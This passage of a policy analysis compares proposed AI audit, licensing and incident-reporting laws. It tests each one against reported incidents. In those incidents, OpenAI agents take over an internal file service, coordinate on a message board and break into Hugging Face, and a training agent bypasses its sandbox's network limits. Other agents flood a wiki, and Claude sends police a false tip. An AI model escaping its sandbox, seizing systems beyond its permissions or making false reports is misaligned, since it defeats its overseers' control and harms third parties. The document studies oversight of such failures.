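| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
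| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who examines models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before a model's release | Government safety standards, and power to block a release |

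Obernolte no longer formally supports Trahan's revision, although Trahan says the two are still talking. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these proposals with a Republican backer, Maloy.

A company that hires its own verifier can favour a lenient one, even if all verifiers are licensed. Government evaluators would solve this problem, because the company could not replace a team whose findings it disliked. The team would also test models before the company used them internally, since failures during internal use can already do damage.

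The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would give companies a reason to look for failures that no reporting rule covers, because they would still have to pay for the harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a different blueprint for federal rules, argues that liability for severe harms would give consequences to a developer's other obligations. It adds that turning this principle into a workable legal standard is the hardest part.

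Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but they object to its timetable. The Secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. Without evaluators inside the companies, the Secretary might not know when to use those powers.

### What the companies have asked for

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. According to Constantin, the proposal defined such an incident as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

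The word "could" would cover near misses. The monitoring duty would also discourage a company from avoiding bad news by not looking for it. But the definition fits the Hugging Face break-in much better than OpenAI's other failures. Agents that filled a German wiki with messages did not need to steal anything confidential. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police would not qualify either. The changes Constantin lists include no outside check on whether the monitoring works.

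In October, Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's preferred bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill then before Congress. The draft would not have required evaluators to have a licence. To block a model, the government would first have had to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas the original FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first and hear the company's objections afterwards. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

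In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a tougher plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would give evaluators time to find a failure before it could spread to the next model.

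David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to serve its own interests. OpenAI faced a similar suspicion in August. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Darren Kimura, an AI chief executive, who said that large companies can absorb the cost of new safeguards more easily than their competitors. OpenAI said that its stronger security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

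The charge that companies back regulation to keep rivals out has some merit when the rules apply to everybody, but less when they apply only to the richest companies. Under the original FRONTIER Act, a start-up with $100 million in revenue would not have needed a licensed verifier. Companies can also capture regulation by weakening it. The leaked draft's unlicensed evaluators would have been cheap for competitors as well as for Anthropic, so the draft looks more like an attempt to limit the government's power over all developers than a plan to keep rivals out.

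### Voluntary auditors and government testing

While Congress debates, the White House has obtained promises from SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By the same date, each company will form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. The companies will set minimum internal standards for these controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

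The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order is also odd, because the auditors arrive a month before the standards they would presumably check.

Companies' record on earlier promises to the White House is not encouraging. Hochberg cites a study that used public information to score 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made from 2023 onwards, and the average score was about half the maximum. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and a coalition of other organisations argued that audits must be mandatory and independent. They also wanted the government to set the safety standards and states to remain free to go further.

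The US government already examines some models before release, but the public can't see how. In August, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration would share its vetting method only with selected companies. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the President has in effect created a licensing system in near-total secrecy and without clear authority from Congress.

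The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre for AI models, is more independent than a private auditor in one respect, because it does not need an AI company's next contract. But its staff work for an administration that also decides which models may be released and when. Officials could press CAISI to pass a favoured company's model or delay another's, and outsiders have little chance of noticing while its testing method is secret.

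Licensed private verifiers would also face this pressure. In the original FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, who grants and revokes the verifiers' licences. As a partial remedy, the bill would make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order and publish the order with sensitive details removed, and the company could challenge it in court.

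The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, with only about five frontier developers, government officials could do the assessments faster and more independently than a private testing industry that hardly exists yet. It also warns that a requirement to pass CAISI's tests is only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools, which would have to keep up with every frontier release. That seems right, and it applies even more to the SAFE AI Act, whose evaluators would also have to monitor internal models.

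### Proposals for overseeing auditors and repairs

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, partly because they do not want to rely entirely on the government's expertise and speed. They recommend that frontier developers in general start at the first of their four assurance levels, and that those closest to the state of the art soon reach the second. At the second level, the auditor gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's own statements and looks more broadly at risks across the company.

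The proposed audits would cover the catastrophes in the state laws as well as errors that harm a single user, theft of users' data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. For example, they would cover a model giving thousands of people bad medical advice, which SB 53 does not. The auditor would examine the whole company, because testing one model can miss failures that arise from how the company's systems and staff work together.

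One proposal would create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" to stop audits from becoming a formality. The government would give final approval to its standards to make them legitimate, but the body could change its methods as fast as the industry changes. It could discipline bad auditors by withdrawing their accreditation. Auditors would earn certificates at several levels and in particular specialities, so a firm that understood network security would not automatically qualify to judge a training process.

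They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they want a waiting period for people who move between auditing and AI companies. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. The best-tested model for this is Gujarat's, which pays auditors from a central fund and assigns them at random. None of the bills in Congress is known to include both features.

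Without a law requiring audits, companies would need other reasons to accept them. Governments could refuse to buy AI systems from unaudited developers, especially for health and defence, but a company with little government business could ignore this pressure. Insurers could also ask for audits once governments settle which AI risks insurers may exclude from their policies.

The original FRONTIER Act comes closest to Hochberg's proposal that developers report incidents, near misses and repairs to an independent body, because the verifier would have to judge the developer's response. However, the verifier would have only seven days and could approve actions that the developer merely "intends to take". Hochberg's comparison of two monitors requires results from the repaired model, so approval of a plan would not show that the failure had been fixed.

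### The designs compared

The designs with enough detail to compare on the same questions look like this:

| | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code | Original FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Brundage and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses and pays | Developer | Developer; the Commission for its own evaluations | Developer, from licensed verifiers | Developer, with new payment models to reduce dependence |
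| What the auditor examines | Compliance and internal controls | The model, with "appropriate" access; the Commission can demand documents and source code | Adequacy of safeguards, with unredacted records, systems and staff | The whole company, with access that depends on the assurance level |
| What triggers an audit | The calendar, once a year | A new model; for the Commission, doubts about compliance or a systemic risk | The calendar, at least twice a year; new information; the regulator's order | The calendar, new releases, serious incidents and automated checks |
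| Who receives the report | State emergency agency and Attorney General | AI Office | Regulator and developer at the same time | Board and executives; regulators in some cases |
| What the public sees | Summary and redacted report | Summaries where they help to assess or reduce risk | Summary and redacted report | Summary or redacted report |
| What follows a bad finding | Recommendations; penalties if the company broke the law | Orders to reduce risk or withdraw a model; fines | A response within 14 days; an emergency order if catastrophe is imminent | Recommendations; further steps depend on the regulator, customers and insurers |

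The differences in the second and third rows probably matter most for finding failures. An auditor who checks whether safeguards work is more likely to find failures than one who checks whether the company followed its own rules, and a regulator that can order an audit after an incident doesn't have to wait for the next scheduled one. All four designs give the developer some choice of auditor. The FRONTIER Act does the most to limit the harm from that choice, because a verifier that misses something risks losing its licence.

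### The Hugging Face break-in under each design

The reporting deadlines depend on two dates: 5 July 2026, when OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken control of an internal file service, and 20 July, when OpenAI recognised the agents that had attacked Hugging Face as its own. Under the main designs, the latest dates for a report would have been roughly these:

| Design | What OpenAI would have had to report | Deadline | Recipient |
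| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably nothing, because nobody was hurt | None | None |
| EU code | The break-in, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Original FRONTIER Act, broad reading | The takeover of the file service, as a loss of control | 8 July | Under Secretary, and state attorneys general who had opted in |
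| Original FRONTIER Act, narrow reading | The break-in, as a loss of control | 23 July | The same |
| SB 53 with OpenAI's changes and the present 15-day deadline | The break-in | 4 August | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Hochberg | The earlier near misses, the break-in and the repairs | Not specified | A new independent body |

OpenAI disclosed this failure on 21 July, though no US law required it to. Most of these deadlines fall after that date, and they would not have revealed the failure sooner, but they would matter for a company less willing to disclose.

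The original FRONTIER Act could have done so, depending on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill does not define. OpenAI's staff had treated the takeover of the file service as a technical problem, and a company lawyer could have argued that agents on an internal server were still under its control. Regulations that listed specific events, such as an agent giving itself administrator rights, would remove this ambiguity. Even then, the report would have arrived on the day the agents began the actions that led to Hugging Face. The Secretary could not have halted the tests without finding a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, and a broken file service would hardly suggest either.

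An audit would have had more time to catch the problem. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed the agents' message board in late May, so a verifier with access to staff and records could have learned of it six weeks before the break-in. A scheduled report might have come months too late, but a verifier already working at the company could have asked why the agents needed a message board and whether the test network was sealed. An Illinois auditor would probably have arrived after the break-in, but could still have told the public, in a redacted report, that staff had dismissed the alarms.

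The MONITOR Act's approval requirement applies before release, so it would not have covered the one of the two models that OpenAI never meant to release. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before internal use, so the evaluators might have been on site when the first alarm went off. That would depend largely on whether a hacking test counts as internal use. After the break-in, Hugging Face could have used the Act's liability rule to seek compensation, which none of the reporting duties would provide.

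The designs also differ in how soon they could have led to an assessment of OpenAI's repairs after the July incident. According to Hochberg, on 20 September another OpenAI agent, this time one in training, bypassed its sandbox's network restrictions and contacted an external service. OpenAI then halted training of its most capable models for the second time in three months. Under the original FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could have ordered an assessment of the repairs in the two months between the incidents. Under Illinois's law, that assessment could have waited until the next yearly audit.
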